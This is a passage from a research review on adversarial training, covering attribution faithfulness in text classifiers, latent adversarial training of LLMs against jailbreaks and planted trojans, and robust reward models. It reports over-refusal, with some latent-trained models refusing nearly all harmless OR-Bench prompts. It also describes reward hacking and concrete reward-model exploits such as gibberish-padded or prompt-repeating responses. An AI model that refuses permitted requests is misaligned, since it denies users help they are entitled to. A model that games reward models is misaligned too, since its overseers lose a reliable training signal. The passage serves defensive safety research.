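In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and two transformers (BERT and DeBERTa) on four datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews), AG (news items) and TREC (questions of six types). For ordinary adversarial training, they attacked the model with synonym swaps, added the altered texts to the training data and retrained the model, repeating this cycle several times. They then compared the integrated gradients of each test text with those of its attacked version.

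The table gives BERT's accuracy under an attack called TextFooler, followed by Kendall's tau. FLAT is Chen and Ji's own method.

| Dataset | No adversarial training | Ordinary adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 4.7%, 0.35 | 5.6%, 0.33 | 12.4%, 0.44 |
| IMDB | 3.8%, 0.38 | 23.3%, 0.34 | 28.4%, 0.46 |
| AG | 11.8%, 0.39 | 30.7%, 0.25 | 32.3%, 0.45 |
| TREC | 37.6%, 0.44 | 40.0%, 0.52 | 55.0%, 0.58 |

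On AG, adversarial training nearly tripled BERT's accuracy under attack, but the attributions became much less consistent. Across four models, four datasets and two attacks, ordinary adversarial training improved accuracy under attack in all 32 comparisons, while tau rose in 14, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 6. The effect on tau seems to depend on the type of network. Tau rose in 10 of 16 comparisons and fell in 3 for the LSTM and the convolutional network, but rose in 4 of 16 and fell in 9 for the transformers.

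FLAT had the highest tau and the highest accuracy under attack in all 32. It learns an importance $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary and multiplies the word's embedding by it. Besides the usual losses on original texts $x$ and attacked texts $x'$, it penalises

$$\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}\big|\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x'_i}\big|$$

so a word and its replacement end up with similar importance. Another term encourages the model to base its answer on a few important words. For the LSTM on SST2, dropping the penalty lowered accuracy under attack from 17.8% to 10.0%, and dropping the other term lowered it to 8.2%. Some of FLAT's stability comes directly from this design, since the importance of a word is the same in every text and the training pulls synonyms together.

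Some word swaps change a sentence's meaning, so inconsistent attributions aren't always a fault. One attack changed "Jacquot's Tosca is a treat" to "Jacquot's Tosca is a cure". The adversarially trained LSTM classified both as positive, but the word with the highest attribution changed from "treat" to "is". A reader might also stop relying on the last word, since "cure" isn't obviously praise for a film.

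These attacks also aimed to change the answer, not the attribution. *DARE* (2023) used three biomedical datasets to test attributions against perturbations designed to change them, and found that adversarial training made attributions significantly more stable. FAR, which trains for stable attributions, improved stability further. Adversarial training can therefore stabilise attributions, but Chen and Ji's transformer results show that one can't assume it will. Training that targets word importance or the attributions themselves has worked more consistently.

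### Faithfulness scores that depend on masking

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), Yoo and Qi found that adversarial training appeared to make attributions more faithful. They used LIME, which scores words by fitting a simple linear model to a classifier's predictions on altered copies of a text. They then deleted the ten highest-scoring words one by one and averaged the drop in confidence. On three sentiment datasets, the drop was larger for adversarially trained BERT models than for ordinary ones. The same was true of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, though the differences were smaller.

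Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, dispute that such scores can compare models at all. Their own version masks words in order of importance until the predicted label changes:

$$\text{Fidelity}=1-\text{average share of words masked before the label changes}$$

If the label never changes, the share counts as 1. They measured this with integrated gradients for BERT and RoBERTa models, before and after training on each of four kinds of attack. This training produced 32 adversarially trained models. The scores below are for unaltered texts and are given as percentages, with the range over the four attacks.

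| Dataset | BERT, before | BERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
| Climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |
| Wikipedia comments | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect, but the change in fidelity differed by task. Fidelity changed by less than four points on reviews and tweets, while it rose for all 16 models on the two toxic-comment detection datasets.

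That rise is weak evidence of faithfulness. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are inoffensive, and hiding words in an inoffensive comment should hardly ever make it toxic. The ordinary RoBERTa model kept its answer on 86% of the comments however many words were hidden, compared with 9% for BERT, and the two were about equally accurate. RoBERTa's low score may therefore reflect sensible behaviour. Adversarial training might simply have changed which label the models predict when most of a text is missing, though nobody tested this.

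Masked texts also look unlike anything in the training data, and Crothers and colleagues show that their embeddings move further from those of real texts as more words are masked. In one example, a model gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. Masking the three most important words lowered this to 72%, but masking two more, which left only "words", raised it to 95%. They accept masking as a way to compare attribution methods on one model, but a difference between models may reflect only how each responds to masked text. This objection also applies to Yoo and Qi's result.

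### Robustness combined with explanation-guided training

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, trained BERT classifiers for both robustness and faithful attributions, using a method called REGEX. The robustness part combines virtual adversarial training on the embeddings with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The explanation-guided part, which needs no human rationales, scores words with integrated gradients during training, masks the lowest-scoring words, and trains the model's attention to move closer to those scores for both the full and the masked text.

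Let $r$ be the highest-scoring words. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses without them, and sufficiency how much it keeps when it sees nothing else:

$$C=\max\big(0,\,f(x)-f(x\setminus r)\big),\qquad S=1-\max\big(0,\,f(x)-f(r)\big)$$

The team rescaled both and averaged them over several sizes of $r$. The ablation on SST used two attribution methods: attention weights multiplied by their gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

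| Training | Sufficiency, attention | Sufficiency, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| REGEX | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Without the robustness part | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Without the explanation-guided part | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The robustness part accounts for most of the gain. Explanation guidance without it left comprehensiveness below that of the ordinary model.

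These comparisons between models again rely on damaged texts, but they include scores for randomly chosen words, which helps to answer the objection in *Robust Infidelity*. On Amazon reviews of musical instruments, REGEX raised sufficiency from 0.21 to 0.82 for DeepLift and from 0.16 to 0.52 for random words, so more than half of DeepLift's gain did not come from choosing better words. DeepLift's lead over random words still grew from 0.05 to 0.30, and on SST it grew from 0.04 to 0.41. Results for other attributions were less favourable. With plain attention weights, comprehensiveness fell on all three Amazon datasets.

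REGEX also made attributions more repeatable. Across copies of the same model trained from different starting weights, the overlap between the top quarter of words (shared words as a fraction of all words in either set) rose from 0.33–0.44 to 0.41–0.56. On faithfulness, the lead over random words is the best evidence that robust training helps, although it comes from one team and the size of the benefit varies with the attribution method. Reporting the same lead for ordinary adversarial training would show whether Yoo and Qi's gains hold when compared with random words.

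### Agreement with the words people mark

*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares a model's output with human rationales directly. Their model uses one BERT encoder both to classify a text and to mark the rationale. Its adversarial training both perturbs embeddings and changes names, places and numbers outside the human rationale. The table gives the $F_1$ score for the marked words, averaged over three runs, on film reviews and on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

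| Adversarial training | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| Embeddings only | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Word changes only | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Both | 50.6 | 57.3 |

Combining the two kinds added nearly three points, several times the spread between runs, while either kind alone added less than one. But because the model learned to mark rationales from human examples, the result shows that adversarial training helped it imitate annotators, not that it made the classifier's own reasons more human. The word changes also followed fixed rules instead of a search for the worst change, and because they left every rationale intact, the model could learn from them which words don't matter.

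Human rationales are an imperfect standard too. The team attributed 24% of the model's errors to incomplete annotation. In one review, the model marked both "it's a very impressive film" and "wonderfully presented story", but the annotators had marked only the first.

*Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) trained recurrent networks without human rationales, perturbing their attention scores instead of their word embeddings. On film reviews, the resulting attention agreed better with human rationales than attention from an ordinary network or from one trained on perturbed embeddings. Perturbing embeddings had mixed effects on a related measure, the correlation between attention and gradient-based importance. The correlation rose on four of six datasets but fell from 0.85 to 0.65 on SST. The gain in agreement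 with people may therefore be specific to perturbing attention. Attention weights are also a disputed guide to what a network uses.

The limited evidence available suggests that adversarial training brings a classifier's attributions closer to human rationales. A cleaner test would be to train the same classifier with and without attacks, show neither version a human rationale, and compare both versions' integrated gradients with the words people marked. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) examines the reverse question of whether models that select a rationale and then classify from it resist attacks better.

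All these experiments used classifiers that are small by current standards. The REGEX paper leaves studies with human participants and large language models to future work. One can compute the same scores for a language model by taking $f$ to be the probability of one chosen word in its answer. A longer answer would need a set of scores for each word, and annotators would have to say which parts of the prompt justify each word.

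## Latent adversarial training in language models

Training a large language model on attacks that change real words takes a lot of computation, because each attack requires a search through many possible prompts. Developers therefore often attack the model's activations instead. In latent adversarial training, an attack alters the activations in a hidden layer, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. Embedding-space training does the same with the word vectors, before the first layer. If hidden layers contain something closer to the concepts people use, training there might bring a model's concepts closer to human ones. There is little evidence on this, and almost all of it concerns one concept, the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

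### Attacking a hidden layer

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a model in two at a chosen layer. The part before it, $f$, turns a text $x$ into activations, and the part after it, $g$, turns those activations into an answer. The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\;y_i\big)$$

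where $y_i$ is the desired answer, $\delta_i$ is the change to the activations, $\epsilon$ limits its size, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two parts. At each step, the model processes a text up to the chosen layer. Projected gradient descent then looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and an update adjusts the weights to lower the loss with that change in place. In a transformer, the attack changes the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

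Casper and colleagues use latent adversarial training to protect a model from failures its developers have not foreseen, though they don't expect a real attacker to tamper with the activations. One such failure is a trojan, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in the training data. If a trojan responds to one nonsense word, a search through possible texts may never find that word. But the word only matters because of the activations it produces, and a small change to the activations might produce the same effect.

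They argue more broadly that a network's layers gradually turn its input into more compressed and abstract representations of the concepts it uses. Many different texts could produce similar activations in a hidden layer, so training against one change to those activations might protect against all of those texts.

### Results on trojans and unfamiliar attacks

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in an image classifier, a text classifier and Meta's open chat model Llama-2-7B-chat. They then trained each model further on clean data while attacking either a hidden layer or the input (the word embeddings, for the two text models). In a control, they added random changes to the hidden layer.

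The benefit was large for images. The team measured the area under a curve of the best available trade-offs between ordinary and robust accuracy. For unfamiliar attacks, this area improved 68% more with latent training than with training against pixel attacks. For text classification, the corresponding advantage over embedding-space training was 1.1%. In Llama 2, latent training removed trojans better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on another. In some settings, every kind of training, including the random control, made the trojans harder to remove.

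The team tried several layers of Llama 2 and found that the fourth of 32 worked best. If abstraction were the main reason the method works, one might expect a deeper layer to do better. The results show that attacking activations can help, but they are weak evidence that it helps because the activations hold abstract concepts.

### Attacks with a chosen goal

The original method looks for any change that makes the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead looked for changes that produce a particular unwanted answer $\tilde y_i$, such as compliance with a harmful request:

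$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\;\tilde y_i\big)$$

The model then learns to give the desired answer despite the changes to its activations. The attacks usually targeted four layers spread evenly through the network and changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens. To limit side effects, training also included ordinary conversations or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on them.

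They tested Llama-3-8B against direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it has learned to refuse. The most successful attack worked 49% of the time on the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% after refusal training with both embedding-space and latent attacks. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method did about as well as adversarial training on actual jailbreak prompts, while using over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

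Latent attacks also helped remove planted triggers from five models and helped models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The unlearned knowledge was still easy to restore. After repeated training on just two examples, models that had unlearned it through other methods regained an average of 74.7% of the lost performance, compared with 59.9% when latent attacks were added.

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that latent adversarial training removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour instead of just suppressing it. They say their results "support but do not yet confirm" this and leave the study of internal mechanisms to later work.

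### Two components in Llama 2

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked inside three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with further embedding-space training and one with latent training at the fourth layer. They took 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and paired each with a harmless request from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For each pair $j$, they recorded the activations at the last token in layer 14 and took the difference:

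$$d_j=h(\text{harmful}_j)-h(\text{harmless}_j)$$

Singular value decomposition breaks such a set of differences into components at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value of component $k$, its share is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_m\sigma_m^2}$$

If all 100 differences lay along one line, the first component would account for 100%.

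| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | Component 1 | Component 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training made refusal easier to approximate with a single vector, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. They also found that this more concentrated representation was easier to remove from the model, so concentration is not a sign of robustness.

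Two directions describe the numbers better than one. The share of component 1 rose by only five points, about as much as it fell after embedding-space training, and the paper reports only one model of each kind, so this rise could be due to chance. The share of component 2 rose from 5% to 20%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Nobody has examined what this component represents. A simple start would be to show people the requests with the highest and lowest values on it and ask how they differ.

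The shares also don't measure the size of the differences. The harmless requests cover many topics, so part of the variation between pairs is unrelated to harm. If latent training made the model represent those topics less distinctly, the leading shares would rise even if its representation of refusal stayed the same. Elimadi found a general effect of this kind in GPT-2 Small, where embedding-space training concentrated the variance of the activations in fewer directions. Embedding-space training did not have this effect on the differences in Llama 2, but repeating the analysis on pairs that differ in something unrelated to harm would show whether the concentration under latent training is specific to refusal.

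Abbas and colleagues also plotted activations from layers 1, 2, 8 and 20 along their two main directions of variation. Harmful and harmless requests looked less clearly separated after latent training than in the other two versions. This is compatible with the more concentrated differences in layer 14, since the plots cover other layers and the shares don't measure separation. The two groups could also be well separated along a direction the plots leave out. A classifier trained on all the activations would be a better test of how separable they are.

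### Harm, refusal and the wording of requests

The contrast comes from people's judgments about which of these requests were harmful, but that doesn't make the resulting direction the human concept of harm, however concentrated it is. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what their directions mean.

The choice of pairs is one reason for doubt. The paper's example pairs a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities with "Give three tips for staying healthy". These requests differ in topic and vocabulary as well as harmfulness, and any of these differences could produce a strong component. A stricter contrast would use requests that share most of their words, such as "How do I break into a career in law?" and "How do I break into a lawyer's office?"

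Even a well-chosen contrast can mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. *HARC* (2026) measured a separate direction for each in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the two were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. If Llama 2 is organised in the same way, layer 14 is a poor place to tell them apart. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divided the activations of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, into regions. All 68 harmful prompts that Gemma refused and Llama answered fell in regions of Llama's activations that contained only harmful prompts. So a model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without refusing the harmful ones.

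*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the low-dimensional representation of refusal in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to repetitive openings in the refusals it was trained on. Training on more varied openings can spread the representation over more directions. A low-dimensional representation may therefore partly reflect a learned stock phrase, which would have little to do with how people think about harm.

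The model's answers can be compared more directly with human judgment. OR-Bench-Hard-1K is a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, which people would generally want a model to answer. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B refused 53% of these prompts before training and 99% after targeted latent training on harmful requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from an overlapping team, reports 99.6% for a latent-trained model. By contrast, the Llama 3 model of Sheshadri and colleagues complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones. The models and training runs differ, but the prompts probably matter too, since those in OR-Bench-Hard-1K were designed to look harmful.

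A model that refuses nearly every harmless prompt of this kind does not separate harmful from harmless requests as people do. It might still represent the difference internally, because a model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless. To test this, researchers could ask people to rate the harmfulness of varied requests, then check whether latent training makes each request's position along the model's harmfulness direction match the ratings more closely.

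### Perturbations that match no text

When an attack changes a hidden layer, there may be no text that produces the changed activations. A person therefore can't confirm that the label should stay the same, as they could by looking at a photograph with altered pixels. Casper and colleagues consider the lack of a matching text part of the appeal of latent adversarial training, since the attack can reach states that a search through texts would miss.

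Texts map to isolated points in a hidden layer's space, as they do in the word embedding space, so almost every point there corresponds to no text. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a related result about steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Under their assumptions, with probability 1, no prompt exactly reproduces the steered activations.

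They also tested this on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. A search algorithm recovered the original prompts from unaltered activations but found no match for the steered ones. Choosing the closest token at each position usually gave back the original prompt, which the model answered normally. The proof does not rule out a prompt that comes close enough to have the same effect. It also covers steering rather than latent adversarial training, but both can move activations to points that no text produces.

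This creates a problem that a well-chosen pixel limit avoids. If an attack moves the activations of a harmless question to where those of a dangerous one would normally be, a different answer might be right. Training would still reward the original answer, so the model would learn to ignore a real difference in meaning. This could contribute to both the weaker separation in Llama 2 and the refusal of harmless prompts, although no study has tested the idea.

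The size limit doesn't rule this out, because distances between activations, like those between word embeddings, depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Casper and colleagues say that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. They tried adjusting for the different ranges of individual neurons, but this made no clear difference.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) makes the attack easier to describe by always removing the same direction, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. It presents this as an approximation of the worst-case change. Removing this direction can still produce unnatural states. In Llama-3-8B, harmless requests do not have values near zero along it, so setting a harmful request's value to zero does not make it look like a harmless one. Harmless requests have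 values closer to zero in Gemma-2B, a smaller model.

### Newer models and concepts other than refusal

Nobody seems to have repeated Abbas and colleagues' analysis on a newer model after latent training, or applied it to a concept other than refusal. Researchers still use latent adversarial training, however. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, uses it to stop three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from leaking private information.

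The personality training of Merzouk and colleagues is the most interesting case for human concepts. They took 66 negative statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and trained models to disagree with them while latent attacks pushed the models towards agreement. The training data contained no harmful requests, yet Qwen3-8B complied with almost no harmful requests after training. It also refused 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, compared with 99% for the model with standard latent training. The team hypothesises that models represent personality traits and harm avoidance in overlapping ways, much as people might connect the two.

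Their control experiments give this only partial support. Training with reversed or shuffled answers, or on traits unrelated to safety, could also make Qwen3-8B stop complying with harmful requests, but it damaged the model's general abilities far more. A model that has lost much of its ability may fail to comply because it can't give a useful answer. Le and colleagues found that training Llama 3 on reversed answers made most attacks more successful. In one case, the success rate rose from 26% to 38%, while training on the intended answers lowered it to 6%. The meaning of the statements therefore seems to matter. Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the direction a model learns for disagreement with its direction for refusal, but have not yet done so.

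The closest recent study of representations, *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), used attacks on text. It trained Mistral-7B on harmful prompts that an attack algorithm kept updating. The direction that best controlled refusal moved from a late layer to an early one, while the effective number of directions stayed near 1.24. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the directions more but left the model much less robust, so the amount of change is a poor guide to robustness. These figures describe average contrasts from several layers and token positions, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares in Llama 2.

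Lan and colleagues also tracked refusals of harmless prompts during training. At step 50, a fixed set of attacks never succeeded, but the model refused every harmless prompt in a test of excessive caution. By step 500, it refused 23% of them, and the attacks succeeded 25% of the time. The team warns that the contrast between harmful and safe prompts may include signals about refusal and policy as well as harmfulness.

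## Robust reward models and human preferences

Developers often train a language model further using scores from a reward model as a stand-in for human approval. The reward model is a second language model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. Reward models are trained to agree with people, whereas in the models covered so far such agreement was at most a side effect of robust training. Researchers can therefore test directly whether a reward model that is harder to fool also agrees more with people.

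### From choices to scores

An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score $R(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a predicted preference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first response 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second.

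The loss involves only responses in the dataset. It does nothing to fix the score of a response unlike any that the annotators saw.

### Over-optimisation as an attack

Researchers call the language model that learns from these scores the policy. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ its starting version. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the policy for drifting away from the way it originally wrote.

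When a policy is first optimised against a reward model, higher scores usually go with better responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which further increases in the reward model's score lower the true reward. It describes an earlier experiment that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. As the policy drifted from its starting point, the gold score rose with the square root of the drift and then declined.

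This is an adversarial problem, because the policy's training searches for anything that raises the score. The policy can write any text, whereas attacks on images limit how much the pixels can change. The reward model fails if it gives a high score to something people would reject. The closest parallels are metamers and the images that Salvatore and colleagues generated from noise, which can also be far from natural inputs. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

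### Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy just to fool a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$, with both sets of scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy earns

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T(x)\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

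Here $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and $C$ keeps the reward in the second case below any reward in the first. The team chose $\lambda$ from 8, 10 and 12. With $\lambda=10$, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 1 with both gets −9. The policy therefore learns to write responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low.

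The team kept only the attacks on which the two models disagreed far more than they do on ordinary responses. They paired each attack, as the loser, with an ordinary response that the target had scored above average. No annotator labelled these pairs. The team added about 1,000 of them to the human data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that model. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made later policies worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

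Bukharin and colleagues first tried the attack on three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacking response to another response but the judge disagreed. Four annotators judged 50 examples per method without knowing which method had produced each response. The last column of the table shows their verdict on a policy that the team had simply trained for three times too long.

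| Reward model | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The reward models had crude faults. Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others. Similarly, the metamers of one speech network were often unrecognisable to another.

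People judged only these attacks. To test whether its retrained reward models produced better policies, the team used DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and another reward model as judges, on 128 prompts. Policies trained on the robust reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the policies' best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that they lost less of it afterwards.

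### Agreement on ordinary pairs

A robust reward model could be one that agrees with people more often on ordinary pairs of responses, or one that does so on responses found by optimisation. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that reason in writing before giving a score. They consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once policies were trained on their scores.

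Adv-RM made almost no difference on ordinary pairs of responses. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the ordinary model scored 83.3% and the robust one 84.0%. A gain this small means little, because the team also used RewardBench scores to decide when to stop training. Two other methods changed the scores more.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and a machine-written paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. If $s$ is the human rating, their loss is

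$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used what they call causal augmentation. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the answer to make it better or worse in one of them. Each rewrite and its original form a training pair with a known winner. To teach the reward model to ignore length and style, the team also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. For these, the loss is

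$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],\qquad \sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy before and after each kind of robust training. The ordinary models differ from cell to cell, so only the change within each cell can be compared across cells.

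| Robust training | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM (Bukharin and colleagues) | 97.2 → 96.1 | 61.2 → 64.0 | 85.4 → 85.1 | 89.4 → 90.7 |
| Paraphrases (Wu and colleagues) | 93.6 → 90.5 | 70.6 → 66.4 | 84.6 → 78.9 | 86.6 → 84.9 |
| Causal augmentation (Srivastava and colleagues) | 97.3 → 96.3 | 58.9 → 65.8 | 69.3 → 84.1 | 91.2 → 95.7 |

Paraphrase training lowered accuracy in every category, and all three methods lowered it slightly on ordinary chat. Causal augmentation brought large gains elsewhere, but it involves no attack. Its closest step to one is a filter that keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model misranks or ranks with low confidence. Its gains may also come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that generates the new answers, which probably encodes more knowledge about safety and reasoning than the 9-billion-parameter reward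 model does. With a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, generating the answers, average accuracy for a similar reward model still rose from 80.6% to 85.2%, so the gain doesn't depend on Gemini in particular.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* gives the cleanest comparison because it trains the same reward model with and without several kinds of attack. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences was 63.3% for the ordinary model, between 62.7% and 63.4% for versions trained on a single method, and 62.9% for a version trained on a combination of attacks. Reward models therefore did not show the gain in both clean and robust accuracy that Croce and colleagues found for image similarity.

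Lower benchmark accuracy doesn't always mean a worse reward model. Wu and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box, while the wrong one always puts it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. A robust reward model that stopped relying on the box would score lower on the original problems without being any worse at judging maths.

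### Reworded and edited responses

That swap is one of 28 changes that Wu and colleagues make to RewardBench to create their benchmark, reWordBench. Others add typing errors, put ten quotation marks on each side of a text, or write "# bad" after every line of both programs in a pair. None of the changes should alter which response is better, although this isn't guaranteed for the machine-written paraphrases. These tests resemble typical adversarial examples, except that nobody searches for the change that does the most damage to a particular model.

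Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy when the text was altered, in many cases falling below chance. Training on paraphrases raised accuracy on the altered pairs from 78.3% to 82.6% for chat and from 65.9% to 69.1% for reasoning, even though most of the alterations did not resemble paraphrases. The paper mainly reports how far accuracy falls when the text changes, which can mislead. For safety prompts, the fall shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because the paraphrase-trained model started from a lower score. Its accuracy on the altered pairs was also lower, at 73.1% compared with 75.3% without the training.

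Paraphrase training does little against an attacker who searches. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* edited rejected responses up to 512 times to make them outscore the preferred one:

| Training | Typos and word shuffling | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that suit the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
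| Embedding-space attacks | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| Combination of attacks | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

These are the attacker's success rates, so lower is better. The combination includes the first two kinds of edit, embedding-space attacks and irrelevant inserted sentences. It helped substantially against the edits used in training but hardly at all against swaps that suit the context. However, those attacks then needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Some of these swaps might correct a mistake in the rejected response, in which case people could agree with the new ranking.

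### Judging the policies

All these teams also tested whether robust reward models lead to better responses, using another model as the judge. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, policies trained with the combined reward model won 46% of comparisons against policies trained with the ordinary one and lost 40% to 43%, which were small but statistically significant differences. A more strongly trained version of the reward model had a higher loss on ordinary pairs than the undefended model, yet its policies also won. This is good evidence that a reward model can become a better training signal without agreeing more with ordinary human choices.

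Srivastava and colleagues had their robust reward model pick the best of $N$ responses and asked GPT-4 to compare its pick with that of an ordinary reward model. With four responses, the robust model won 28% of the time and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The gap is wider with 32 responses because there were fewer ties. Excluding ties, the robust model won 67% of comparisons both times. In Wu and colleagues' study, the robust reward model won up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also generated the paraphrases used for training, so it may have favoured the robust model.

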